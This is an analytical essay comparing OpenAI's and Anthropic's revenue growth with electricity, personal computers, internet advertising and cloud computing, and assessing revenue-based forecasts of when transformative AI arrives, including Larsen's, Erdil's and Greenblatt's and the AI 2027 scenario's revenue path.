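OpenAI's revenue kept growing after its first surge ended. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) compared a single exponential trend with one that could change slope once, allowing the change only if it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The better model changed slope at the end of 2023, with growth of 13.8x a year before then and 3.2x a year from then until August 2025. At the slower rate, revenue would have reached about $61 billion by the end of November 2026, but the reported figure was $50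 billion. Despite its flat autumn, OpenAI has roughly tripled its revenue every year for almost three years since the surge ended.

Among companies listing their shares, the discount-voucher company Groupon is the closest match for Anthropic's growth rate, and a less encouraging one. Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history* compares Anthropic's 1,300% revenue growth in the first half of 2026 with Groupon's 2,200%, the only higher rate at listing. Groupon's revenue later peaked at about $3 billion a year and then fell by more than 80%. But Groupon had grown from a much smaller base, about $30 million compared with Anthropic's $1.16 billion, and its merchants could easily stop offering vouchers that lost them money.

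The size of the market gives another reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI made a speculative estimate of what OpenAI could earn from current and near-term products. It assumed that they would raise productivity by 10% on tasks that people can do remotely, that these tasks make up about 20% of world output, and that OpenAI would capture 10% of the gain:

$$10\% \times 20\% \times \$110 \text{ trillion} \times 10\% = \$220 \text{ billion a year}$$

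OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate of $131 billion is already 60% of the estimated $220 billion. Growing 6x a year, it would reach the full amount in less than four months. If the estimate is roughly right, growth must soon slow unless the models get better at more of this work or developers capture more of the gain.

### Electricity, computers, the internet and the cloud

Companies can grow by taking customers from each other, so forecasters also compare AI with whole technologies. This requires a revenue series for each technology, and no series covers all of a technology's economic activity. For electricity, the US Census Bureau counted the income of power stations. For personal computers, the research firm Dataquest estimated sales of $1.8 billion in 1980, just under $3 billion in 1981 and $4.9 billion in 1982, according to *Time* magazine's "Machine of the Year" article. The Interactive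 Advertising Bureau tracks US internet advertising, which is only one source of online revenue. Synergy Research Group tracks worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, the computing that companies rent over the internet.

The dates in the table are approximate. The figures for electricity, computers and advertising are shares of US output, and those for cloud computing and AI are shares of world output.

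| Technology | First sales | Passed 0.1% of output | Growth a year around then | Passed 1% of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 1882 | Before 1902 (under 20 years) | 1.2x, from 1902 to 1907 | Between 1917 and 1922 (35 to 40 years) |
| Personal computers | 1975 | 1982 (7 years) | 1.6x | Probably never |
| Internet advertising | 1994 | 2006 (12 years) | 1.4x | Not by 2024 (30 years) |
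| Cloud infrastructure | 2006 | 2019 (13 years) | 1.4x | Not yet |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2020 | 2026 (6 years), by run-rate | 6x | Not yet |

AI did not reach 0.1% of output much sooner than personal computers did. It reaches that share in 2026 only because its figure is a run-rate, while the other rows use a full year's sales. But a technology usually takes longer to reach 0.1% of the world's output than 0.1% of its home country's, so measuring AI against world output makes its growth look slower.

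AI's growth rate at that size is much more unusual. Personal computer sales were growing by about 60% a year when they passed 0.1% of world output, and none of the other older technologies grew that fast. Electricity took at least 15 years to grow from 0.1% to 1%, and the other three hadn't reached 1% by the latest dates in the table. If AI passed 1% by 2030, that would be unprecedented among these technologies.

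Revenue is a poor guide to how much these technologies eventually affected the economy. Personal computer sales probably never reached 1% of US output, partly because prices fell as volumes rose. Yet many economists credit computers and the internet with much of the jump in US productivity growth after 1995, when output per hour went from growing about 1.5% a year, as it had for two decades, to growing nearly twice as fast for about ten years. Cloud computing brought in far more revenue without a comparable jump in productivity growth. Forecasters therefore can't treat a particular revenue share, such as 1%, as the point at which a technology starts to transform the economy.

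### Why factories took forty years

The economic historian Paul David studied the delay after electrification in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). When it was published, economists were puzzled that companies had bought so many computers with so little effect on measured productivity. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

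Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. By the early 1920s they supplied a little over half, and manufacturing productivity did not accelerate sharply until then. David estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts running the length of the building, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with large motors and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one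 machine without stopping the others. Few owners wanted to pay for these changes while their old buildings and engines still worked, so much of the gain came only as new factories were built.

An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. The staff write letters faster, but each claim still passes through the same six departments. Redesigning the process might save far more, but it would take years of argument about who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake.

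*General Purpose Technologies* (1995), by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, explains why such changes come late. In their account, a general-purpose technology keeps improving and makes its users' own innovations more productive. A better motor makes it worthwhile to design a better factory, and better factories raise the demand for motors. But the motor maker and the factory each capture only part of the benefit their innovations bring to the other, so each invests less than would be best for both and may wait for the other to invest first.

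Coding largely avoided this problem. AI developers employ programmers, so they could design Claude Code and Codex for work they knew well and keep the gains from using these tools in-house. A developer that wants to change how hospitals discharge patients needs those hospitals to redesign their procedures. Rapid growth in coding revenue is therefore weak evidence that other industries will adopt AI as quickly.

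### Railways, fibre and investors who lost money

Investors can lose heavily on a technology that transforms the economy. British railway shares fell by about two-thirds between their 1845 peak and 1850. Over the same five years, the network grew from about 2,400 miles to about 6,000, and passengers and freight kept shifting to rail. Investors had paid too much for the lines and built too many that competed with one another.

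In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed, partly because of a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996 but had since slowed to roughly doubling every year. The companies had assumed that a real surge would continue when it had already ended. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, though their cables later carried traffic for a much larger internet.

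Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5x a year, almost exactly Anthropic's revenue growth in the year to October 2026. Anthropic's growth is much better documented than the telecoms industry's claim was, but a supplier that builds data centres assuming this growth will continue is taking a similar risk. Epoch AI notes that several technology booms turned to busts simply because the value arrived later than investors expected.

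AI developers need rapid growth to make the payments they have promised. OpenAI has committed to buying around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and it recently cut the size and target valuation of its latest funding round, according to Hindustan Times. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending on computing.

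Anthropic has borrowed little, which should help it survive a bad year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts its debt at $6.2 billion at the end of September 2026, compared with the roughly $41 billion WorldCom owed when it failed. But Anthropic could issue up to $42 billion in notes to the chip maker Broadcom, and it is starting to buy its own chips and install them in rented data centres. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, this should make it a more capital-intensive business. It would then be more like a railway company, which has to pay for its track even when demand is low.

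Sales can also fall temporarily in an industry that goes on to succeed. US internet advertising dropped from $8.1 billion in 2000 to $6.0 billion in 2002, largely because failed start-ups stopped buying it. It passed its 2000 peak in 2004, and internet use grew throughout. If AI revenue fell, a forecaster should check whether the amount of work AI completed and the number of active users were falling too. If neither was, the cause would more likely be lower prices or customers who had run out of investors' money.

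But even a temporary slump would count against short timelines. Internet advertising took four years to recover, and a slump that long would take up most of a five-year timeline to transformative AI. Less revenue and investment would also mean fewer chips for training. The railway and telecoms cases are therefore a much better defense of the claim that AI will eventually transform the economy than of the claim that it will do so soon.

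### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

AI developers reach people through phones, internet connections and cloud accounts that those people already have, whereas electricity companies had to run wires to every customer. This helps explain why AI sales grew so quickly, but it also makes fast sales weaker evidence of economic change than they were for electricity. Power stations' sales passed 1% of US output at about the time factories were being rebuilt around motors. AI sales could reach the same share while most offices still work as they did in 2022.

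AI differs less from earlier technologies in how it is supplied. Developers still need chips, buildings and power, so the pace of construction could slow AI's growth even if every customer were ready to buy.

Unlike a motor, which couldn't redraw the plan of a factory, AI may be able to do some of its own installation. For example, a coding agent can read a bank's old software and write the connections to a new system. Epoch AI suggests that AI could also help people work out how to use it. So far, there is little sign that this has removed the organisational delay. In McKinsey's survey, wider use of agents hadn't raised the share of respondents who reported an effect on profit. Hindustan Times reports that companies have also begun to limit what their engineers spend on AI, after using as many tokens as possible was briefly fashionable earlier in 2026.

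The largest difference is that AI may speed up its own development. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people still did most of the research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, and there is no obvious counterpart to this in the history of the dynamo.

Faster research could keep revenue growing even if every product follows the usual pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new level of capability opens a market three times as large as the last. If a new level arrives every two years, revenue grows about 1.7x a year over the long run. If AI-assisted research cuts the wait to one year, revenue triples each year, provided customers adopt each level as quickly as it arrives. Electricity's history gives a reason to doubt this, because customers still reorganising around one level may not be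 ready to pay for the next.

How much that history matters depends on what the AI can do. Factories needed decades because people had to redesign their work around a machine that supplied only power. Today's AI tools are similar, since someone has to decide which tasks to hand over and check the results. If an AI could do a claims handler's whole job, the insurer might not have to redesign the work, because it could give the AI the same files and manager. The forty years David describes are therefore good evidence about how slowly companies will absorb today's models, but much weaker evidence about the kind of AI that short timelines predict.

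## Extrapolate revenue to a transformative level

Most fast-growing technologies slowed long before they made up a large part of the economy. A forecaster who thinks AI might not slow can ask when its revenue would reach a level that only transformative AI could plausibly earn. The calculation needs a starting revenue $R_0$, a yearly growth factor $g$ and a revenue level $R^*$ that marks the milestone:

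$$\text{years to milestone} = \frac{\ln(R^*/R_0)}{\ln g}$$

The table starts from Anthropic's run-rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026, the highest of any developer.

| Growth a year | Years to $1 trillion | Date | Years to $10 trillion | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10x | 1.1 | December 2027 | 2.1 | December 2028 |
| 5x | 1.6 | May 2028 | 3.0 | October 2029 |
| 3x | 2.3 | February 2029 | 4.4 | March 2031 |
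| 2x | 3.6 | June 2030 | 6.9 | October 2033 |

Anthropic's revenue has grown by 10x a year or more since 2023, and in the latest quarter it grew at an annual rate of close to 5x. OpenAI's has grown by about 3x a year since the end of 2023, and in 2025 the company projected growth of 2x a year up to 2028. At any of these four rates, revenue would reach $1 trillion within five years. But $1 trillion is less than 1% of world output, so the date when revenue reaches it means little unless the forecaster has a reason to connect that revenue with a particular level of capability.

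### Larsen's argument for AGI by the end of 2028

Early in 2026, Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, used this method to argue for short timelines. Anthropic's revenue had grown about 10x a year for three years and stood at about $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen guessed that the leading company's annual revenue would be between $100 billion and $10 trillion when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. He defined AGI as AI whose removal would slow AI research more than removing the human researchers would. If growth continued at 10x a year, Anthropic's revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates.

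Larsen was more confident in the revenue range than in the growth rate. He thought revenue tracked real-world effects much more directly than benchmark scores or computing power did. But his reasons for the two ends of the range are weaker than they look.

He set the lower bound at $100 billion because AGI in 2026 seemed unlikely. The bound therefore rests on a belief about timelines and can't also be evidence for them. Critics replied that Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, and neither is anywhere near AGI. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Walmart mostly sells things people would have bought elsewhere, but it shows that $100 billion is ordinary revenue for a large company. Anthropic would pass that amount in December 2026 at any growth rate between 5x and 10x a year.

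He set the upper end at $10 trillion because one company earning about a tenth of world output would suggest that the whole AI industry was earning 50% to 100% of world output. But Anthropic currently accounts for about 60% of the combined run-rate of Anthropic and OpenAI. If it kept that share, $10 trillion for Anthropic would mean about $16 trillion for the two together, or 14% of world output. The industry could reach half of world output only if other AI companies earned far more than these two combined.

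The supply of computing power limits how fast revenue can grow, because revenue is computing power multiplied by revenue per unit of computing power. According to an estimate in a reply to Larsen, Anthropic's compute would only roughly triple in each of 2027 and 2028. To grow revenue 10x a year, the company would have to more than triple its revenue per unit of compute each year. It earned $1.72 per dollar of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. If compute spending tripled and revenue grew tenfold each year, that figure would rise to about $5.70 after one year and $19 after two.

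Anthropic could get part of the way by moving chips from research to serving customers. Serving customers took about 27% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026, so using every chip for that would multiply sales by at most 3.7, a one-time gain. Doing so would also end the training that future sales depend on. Once every chip was serving customers, each would have to do more valuable work. The 3x row is for forecasters who doubt that this will happen.

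Forecasters raised the same objection in April 2026, and it would have misled them. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project said that extrapolating straight lines put Anthropic at $100 billion and OpenAI at $60 billion by the end of the year. The project found this hard to believe because Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, so it would need much higher margins or have to sacrifice research. Anthropic reached $81 billion by the end of October, partly because its margins did rise sharply, and OpenAI was at $50 billion a month later. But margins can't rise that much again, because Anthropic already keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs.

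### Is the argument circular?

One critic compared Larsen's argument to predicting that a puppy will soon be bigger than any dog that has ever lived because it has doubled in size in a few weeks, then concluding that it must be a mutant because only a mutant could grow that big. Similarly, if only AGI could earn $10 trillion, forecasting that Anthropic will earn that much amounts to forecasting AGI.

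The critic is right about the logic. If $10 trillion requires AGI, then

$$P(\$10\text{ trillion by 2028}) \le P(\text{AGI by 2028})$$

Larsen's argument implies that a forecaster who gives AGI by 2028 a 10% chance can't consistently give the revenue trend a 40% chance of lasting that long. A forecaster who holds both beliefs has to change at least one, but the argument doesn't determine which.

Larsen's defenders answered that people know how big dogs get, whereas AI could in principle do all the work that people do. That is a good reason not to assume a low ceiling, but not a reason to expect growth to continue until it reaches the ceiling. Anthropic's revenue so far is evidence because it could have been much lower, but its 2028 revenue on the same trend is only a prediction, which a forecaster shouldn't count as further support.

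The objection applies only to high thresholds. Anthropic can probably pass $100 billion in revenue with the models it already sells, so forecasting that amount doesn't assume AGI, but reaching it also wouldn't show that AGI had arrived. Reaching a higher threshold would be better evidence of AGI, but forecasting that it will be reached would depend more on assuming AGI.

### Could today's AI earn trillions?

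One objector imagined a model in the top 0.1% at some disciplines and poor at others. The objector guessed that the world already spends about $10 trillion a year on engineering, medical and legal work. Such a model could be sold to do that work and still be unable to run a research programme or repair a boiler. Systems not much better than today's might also generate that much revenue after another decade of adoption.

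A defender of Larsen's argument accepted this and narrowed the claim to roughly the next two years. The defender argued that slow adoption could hardly explain $10 trillion in revenue by 2029, and that the more likely cause would be an AI that could simply take over professionals' jobs.

The revenue threshold has to be higher if growth is slow. At 10x a year, Anthropic would reach $10 trillion in December 2028, which would be strong evidence of something like AGI. At 2x, it would get there in October 2033, after seven years of ordinary adoption, so the same revenue would be much weaker evidence. The dates in the table's slow-growth rows are therefore too early for AGI, because a forecaster using those rows should require more revenue.

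Larsen's revenue range also has no secure lower end, because a developer could use AGI for its own research before selling it.

### Working backwards from the size of the economy

Other forecasters have chosen a threshold by estimating how much money a given economic change would involve. Erdil did this for full automation of remote work. About 60% of US output goes to workers, and 46% of US wages go to jobs that people can do from home, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

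He then extrapolated Nvidia's revenue, which includes chip sales to large technology companies as well as AI developers and appears in regular public filings. At a constant growth rate, it would reach $20 trillion seven to eight years after April 2025.

Using the full wage bill as the threshold assumes that AI will cost as much as the people it replaces. If it did the same work for a tenth of the wages, sellers would receive $2 trillion, and their revenue would reach that level 1.4 years sooner if it grew 5x a year, or 3.3 years sooner if it grew 2x a year. Erdil has a reason to expect high prices, since he thinks the first AI systems able to do all remote work will need at least as much computation as the brains of the people now doing it. But Nvidia receives only part of what customers pay for AI, so its revenue could stay well below $20 trillion even if AI were doing all the work.

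Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Erdil in 2025 with an extrapolation that included value developers don't capture. He estimated that AI companies would earn about $20 billion that year, half of it in the US, and that their revenue had been tripling annually. He guessed that AI raises US output by ten times what its developers earn, so it would account for a fifth of US output, about $6 trillion, once US revenue reached $600 billion. If revenue kept tripling annually, that would happen in early or mid-2029. Most of the gain would come in the final year, with the economy growing by about 10%.

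Greenblatt gave this about a 35% chance of happening before 2030. He thought progress or investment might stall, chip factories might run out of capacity around 2029, or past growth might have come from a few industries with limited demand. Growth could also speed up if AI became useful enough to prompt more adoption or helped companies adopt it. He didn't particularly like the method. He thought it showed that very short timelines are plausible but didn't rule out a median date arbitrarily far in the future.

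With late 2026 revenue, Greenblatt's method gives a slightly earlier date. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate is about $65 billion, which would reach $600 billion in late 2028 if it tripled each year. The multiplier affects the date more than the newer data does. If developers capture half the value they create, which is the top of the plausible range, the threshold is $3 trillion and the date moves to spring 2030.

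The simplest threshold is revenue equal to most of the world economy. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project extrapolated from revenue of about $20 billion growing 4.1x a year and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The project gave this method some weight but preferred to extrapolate capabilities, because revenue trends change often and nobody knows what revenue corresponds to AGI.

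| Forecast | Starting revenue | Growth a year | Threshold | Milestone | Date at constant growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larsen | $10 billion, Anthropic | 10x | $100 billion to $10 trillion | AI matters more than people to AI research | End of 2026 to end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | $10 billion, US only | 3x | $600 billion | AI makes up a fifth of US output | Early to mid-2029 |
| AI Futures Project | $20 billion, leading developers | 4.1x | $100 trillion | AI revenue is most of the world economy | End of 2031 |
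| Erdil | Nvidia's revenue | about 2x | $20 trillion | Full automation of remote work | 2032 to 2033 |

### What happens if growth slows

Erdil didn't expect the growth rate to stay constant. He noted that Nvidia had been adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue every quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was slowing. He also cited internet companies, whose revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has since doubled at most twice after inflation.

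His preferred forecast has the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. To apply this to Anthropic, let *d* be the fraction by which the growth rate falls per doubling. Then

$$\text{years} = \frac{(R^*/R_0)^k - 1}{k \ln g}, \qquad k = -\log_2(1-d)$$

where *g* is now the growth factor at the start. When *d* is 50%, revenue grows in a straight line. The next table starts from $81 billion and 5x a year.

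| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 30% (Erdil) | 3.2 | 13 |
| 50% (straight line) | 7.1 | 76 |

A mild slowdown in revenue growth might not lead to multi-decade timelines, although Erdil wrote that any slowdown would, even though the exact figure of 30% is important for the date. If revenue has to rise 200-fold and starts by doubling every year, the rise takes 7.6 years at a constant growth rate, about 12 years if the growth rate falls by 10% with each doubling, and 40 years if it falls by 30%.

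ICONIQ, an investor, has data cited by Schubert that suggest an even sharper slowdown. Once fast-growing software companies pass $50 million in revenue, their growth rates tend to drop by a third to a half with each doubling. OpenAI hasn't followed that pattern. Its revenue has doubled between four and five times since the end of 2023, when it was growing about 3.2x a year. If its growth rate had fallen 30% with each doubling, it would now be growing by about 25% a year, but its run-rate grew 2.5x between the start of 2026 and the end of November. Nvidia's revenue has also grown faster than Erdil's straight line, and was still roughly doubling each year in 2026.

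OpenAI's growth fell abruptly after the surge that followed ChatGPT and then held fairly steady until it stalled in the autumn of 2026. Growth may therefore not slow smoothly. It could stay at 3x for two years and then drop to 1.2x when developers run out of new uses to sell. A forecaster can model this with different growth rates for different years, but has to guess when the drop will come.

Revenue of $81 billion growing at a constant 5x per year would reach $1 trillion in 1.6 years. Changing one of these inputs at a time shows which matters most.

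| Input changed | Range tried | Years to the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting revenue | $131 billion (with OpenAI) to $67 billion (Anthropic, net of a high cloud fee) | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Threshold | $100 billion to $10 trillion | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Growth at the start | 10x to 2x | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| Fall in growth rate per doubling | None to 50% | 1.6 to 7.1 |

The accounting differences that make developers' revenue figures hard to compare change the projected date by about five months. Assumptions about how quickly growth slows change it by more than five years, and by decades if the threshold is $10 trillion. A forecaster should therefore spend much more time on whether growth will slow than on the starting figure.

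### Fitting revenue to capability

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tried to make the growth rate depend on its cause. Its forecasters fitted revenue to capability instead of to time, using the leading developer's annualised revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so

$$R = R_0 \times 10^{(\text{ECI} - \text{ECI}_0)/15}$$

Under this formula, going from $81 billion to $1 trillion in revenue takes 16.4 points. The project estimated progress at 15 points a year, so this would take 1.1 years, the same as with 10x annual revenue growth. Revenue would reach $1 trillion in under seven months if AI-assisted research doubled the pace of progress, or in 2.2 years if slower data-centre construction halved it. Extrapolating revenue over time can't account for either effect without a separate guess.

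The forecasters adjusted the fitted slope by judgement because the formula omits other causes of revenue growth, such as higher margins and a larger share of compute going to customers. They expected revenue growth to slow soon, so they used a median current rate of 5x to 7x a year. If capability rises 15 points a year, revenue then grows tenfold every 18 to 21 points instead of the fitted 15. They also acknowledged that revenue might not be an exponential function of capability.

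Anthropic's recent history supports the caution, since revenue seems to respond to capability much less regularly than the formula implies. If the formula held with a fixed slope, the doubling in the pace of progress that METR estimated would have squared the company's annual revenue growth factor, from about 12x to 144x. Growth stayed at about 12x. Anthropic's own capability index isn't identical to Epoch AI's, and a chip shortage may have limited sales, but the gap is very large.

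To estimate a date, the forecasters then guess the leading company's revenue when it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which it would rather lose its human engineers than stop using AI for coding. Little evidence constrains this guess. A company could reach the milestone while most customers still used AI for customer service and homework, or after it had sold coding agents to every software firm.

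### Why the forecasters trust coding uplift more

Coding uplift has a clearer threshold. If AI makes software engineers *U* times as fast, the gain is *U* − 1, and the project's simple model assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate:

$$\text{months to Automated Coder} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put current uplift $U_0$ at 2x, uplift at the milestone $U_{AC}$ at 20x and the doubling time *D* at five months. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At that rate this takes 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

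The choice of uplift threshold barely affects the result. The project's full model estimates a 32x uplift at the milestone, and using that figure instead adds less than four months. By comparison, revenue growing 5x a year would take almost three years to go from the bottom of Larsen's range to the top.

However, current uplift is much harder to measure than current revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x. Kokotajlo's other numbers give 13 months if current uplift is 4x and 44 months if it is 1.04x. Using uplift is still an improvement on guessing what revenue will be at Automated Coder, because better studies can narrow the range of uplift estimates now, whereas nobody can observe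 that revenue until the milestone arrives.

The doubling time also depends partly on judgement. Survey answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies the gain doubled every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about three and a half months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model. He then lengthened it to five months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower.

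The third method, extrapolating METR's task lengths, measures coding ability more directly than revenue does. But nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the inputs for every method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but may still have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Their final forecasts, which assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, still differed widely.

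| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### The November update and the part revenue played

Kokotajlo's forecast moved earlier throughout 2026, mostly for reasons other than revenue. In April, his median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* attributes the change to a new version of METR's test suite, results from newer models, a shorter estimated doubling time for task lengths, and a threshold he lowered because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The post mentions Claude Code's revenue as a sign that coding agents had become much more useful, but not as a reason for the change.

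The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can fully automate AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

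METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

They then forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways. Extrapolating research taste, meaning how well AI chooses and interprets experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027. Their existing model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate.

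None of these methods extrapolates revenue. Revenue could have had a small indirect effect, since the August model combined it with the other two methods and the November analysis reused that model's settings. But the forecasters moved their dates because of evidence about research inside Anthropic, so it is a mistake to cite the November update as a revenue-based forecast.

Revenue alone would have moved the forecast slightly later. Anthropic's revenue run-rate was just over $65 billion at the end of July. At the growth of 5x to 7x a year that the forecasters assumed in August, it should have reached $97 billion to $106 billion by the end of October, but it reached $81 billion. Starting from that lower figure and keeping the forecasters' growth rate delays every threshold by about a month and a half. If the run-rate instead kept growing as it did in those three months, about 2.4x a year,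 it would not reach $1 trillion until late 2029.

Revenue therefore gives some support to people who distrust the November update, though one slow summer at one company is weak evidence. A sceptic of intelligence explosions quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also thought METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much". Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He reports that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But his data come mainly from OpenAI and Google, so they can't show whether METR was right about Anthropic.

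thezvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were reacting late to things that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace of development. Customers' spending is one of the few large sources of evidence that doesn't depend on those statements or on access to the developers' research, which is a reason to keep tracking it even though it currently gives a much less precise date.

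## Compare reported revenue with what short and long timelines predict

Revenue gives only a rough date for transformative AI, but forecasters can also start from a view about timelines, work out how much revenue it implies over the next few years, and compare that with actual sales. Even people who disagree about how much money AGI would earn can then find out whose expectations were closer.

### Turning a timeline into a revenue path

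A revenue path gives a figure for a company's revenue, by a specified measure, at each of several dates. To make one, a forecaster estimates when they expect each capability to arrive and what customers would pay for it, then checks that the developer would have enough chips to serve those customers. They also have to guess how long the developer would withhold a new model from customers.

Each figure needs a range. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) described how OpenAI could reach about $100 billion in ARR by mid-2027 if AI progressed as fast as in a well-known short-timeline scenario. FutureSearch's ordinary forecast for that date was $39 billion, with an 80% interval of $11 billion to $70 billion. It thought that even $70 billion would require agents that could replace human workers. With both forecasts, a forecaster can say in advance that $40 billion would be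 unsurprising and that $100 billion would be evidence for the fast scenario.

Once real figures arrive, the forecaster can calculate how fast events are moving along the path:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{months the path allowed for reaching the reported revenue}}{\text{months it actually took}}$$

A pace of 0.5 means revenue is growing half as fast as the scenario predicted. If other measures show a similar pace, the forecaster can lengthen the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. The AI Futures Project uses its own predictions this way.

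### The revenue path in *AI 2027*

The scenario FutureSearch had in mind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of a short timeline. It describes month by month how OpenBrain, a fictional leading developer, automates its own research. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. According to the AI Futures Project's web version, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

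The projected revenue figures come mostly from a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean started from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and assumed that growth would slow only gradually because agents would attract high-paying subscribers. The table compares his projection with the reported figures. The 2026 totals for the real companies are estimates based on each earning fourth-quarter revenue at its latest reported pace.

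| Measure | *AI 2027* | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in 2025 | $14 billion | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Run-rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | $20 billion | over $9 billion |
| Revenue in 2026 | $45 billion (supplement) or $35 billion (web version) | about $35 billion | about $54 billion |
| Run-rate, end of 2026 | $50 billion to $55 billion | $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |
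| Run-rate, mid-2027 | about $100 billion | | |
| Revenue in 2027 | $140 billion | | |

OpenAI is almost exactly on the scenario's path, with a pace of about 1.0, and Anthropic is well ahead of it. If OpenBrain's revenue grows steadily from $55 billion at the end of 2026 to $100 billion in mid-2027, it reaches $81 billion in late April 2027, about 25 months after the scenario's publication. Anthropic reached that level in 19 months, so its pace is 1.3. Its figures include the cloud companies' cut, but it would be ahead even without that money. Anthropic is the fairer comparison for 2026 because the scenario follows whichever company leads.

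The next year of the path now looks easy to match. If Anthropic's run-rate were still $81 billion at the start of 2027, the company could earn $140 billion that year by growing its run-rate a little less than 3x over the year.

Customers are paying more for weaker AI than the AI 2027 scenario assumed. With the same steady growth, OpenBrain's run-rate is about $74 billion at the end of March 2027, when it has a superhuman coder. Anthropic passed that figure in October 2026, but in August Kokotajlo gave only a 10% chance that a comparable milestone, the Automated Coder, would arrive by January 2027.

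The forecast and reported revenue also come from different sources. In FutureSearch's breakdown, two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue in mid-2027 comes from agents that do the work of assistants, customer-service staff, engineers and researchers with little supervision, and API sales contribute little growth. Anthropic earned most of its revenue from usage fees, much of it probably for coding tools that programmers still supervise. It reached four-fifths of the $100 billion eight months early without selling agents to replace workers on that scale.

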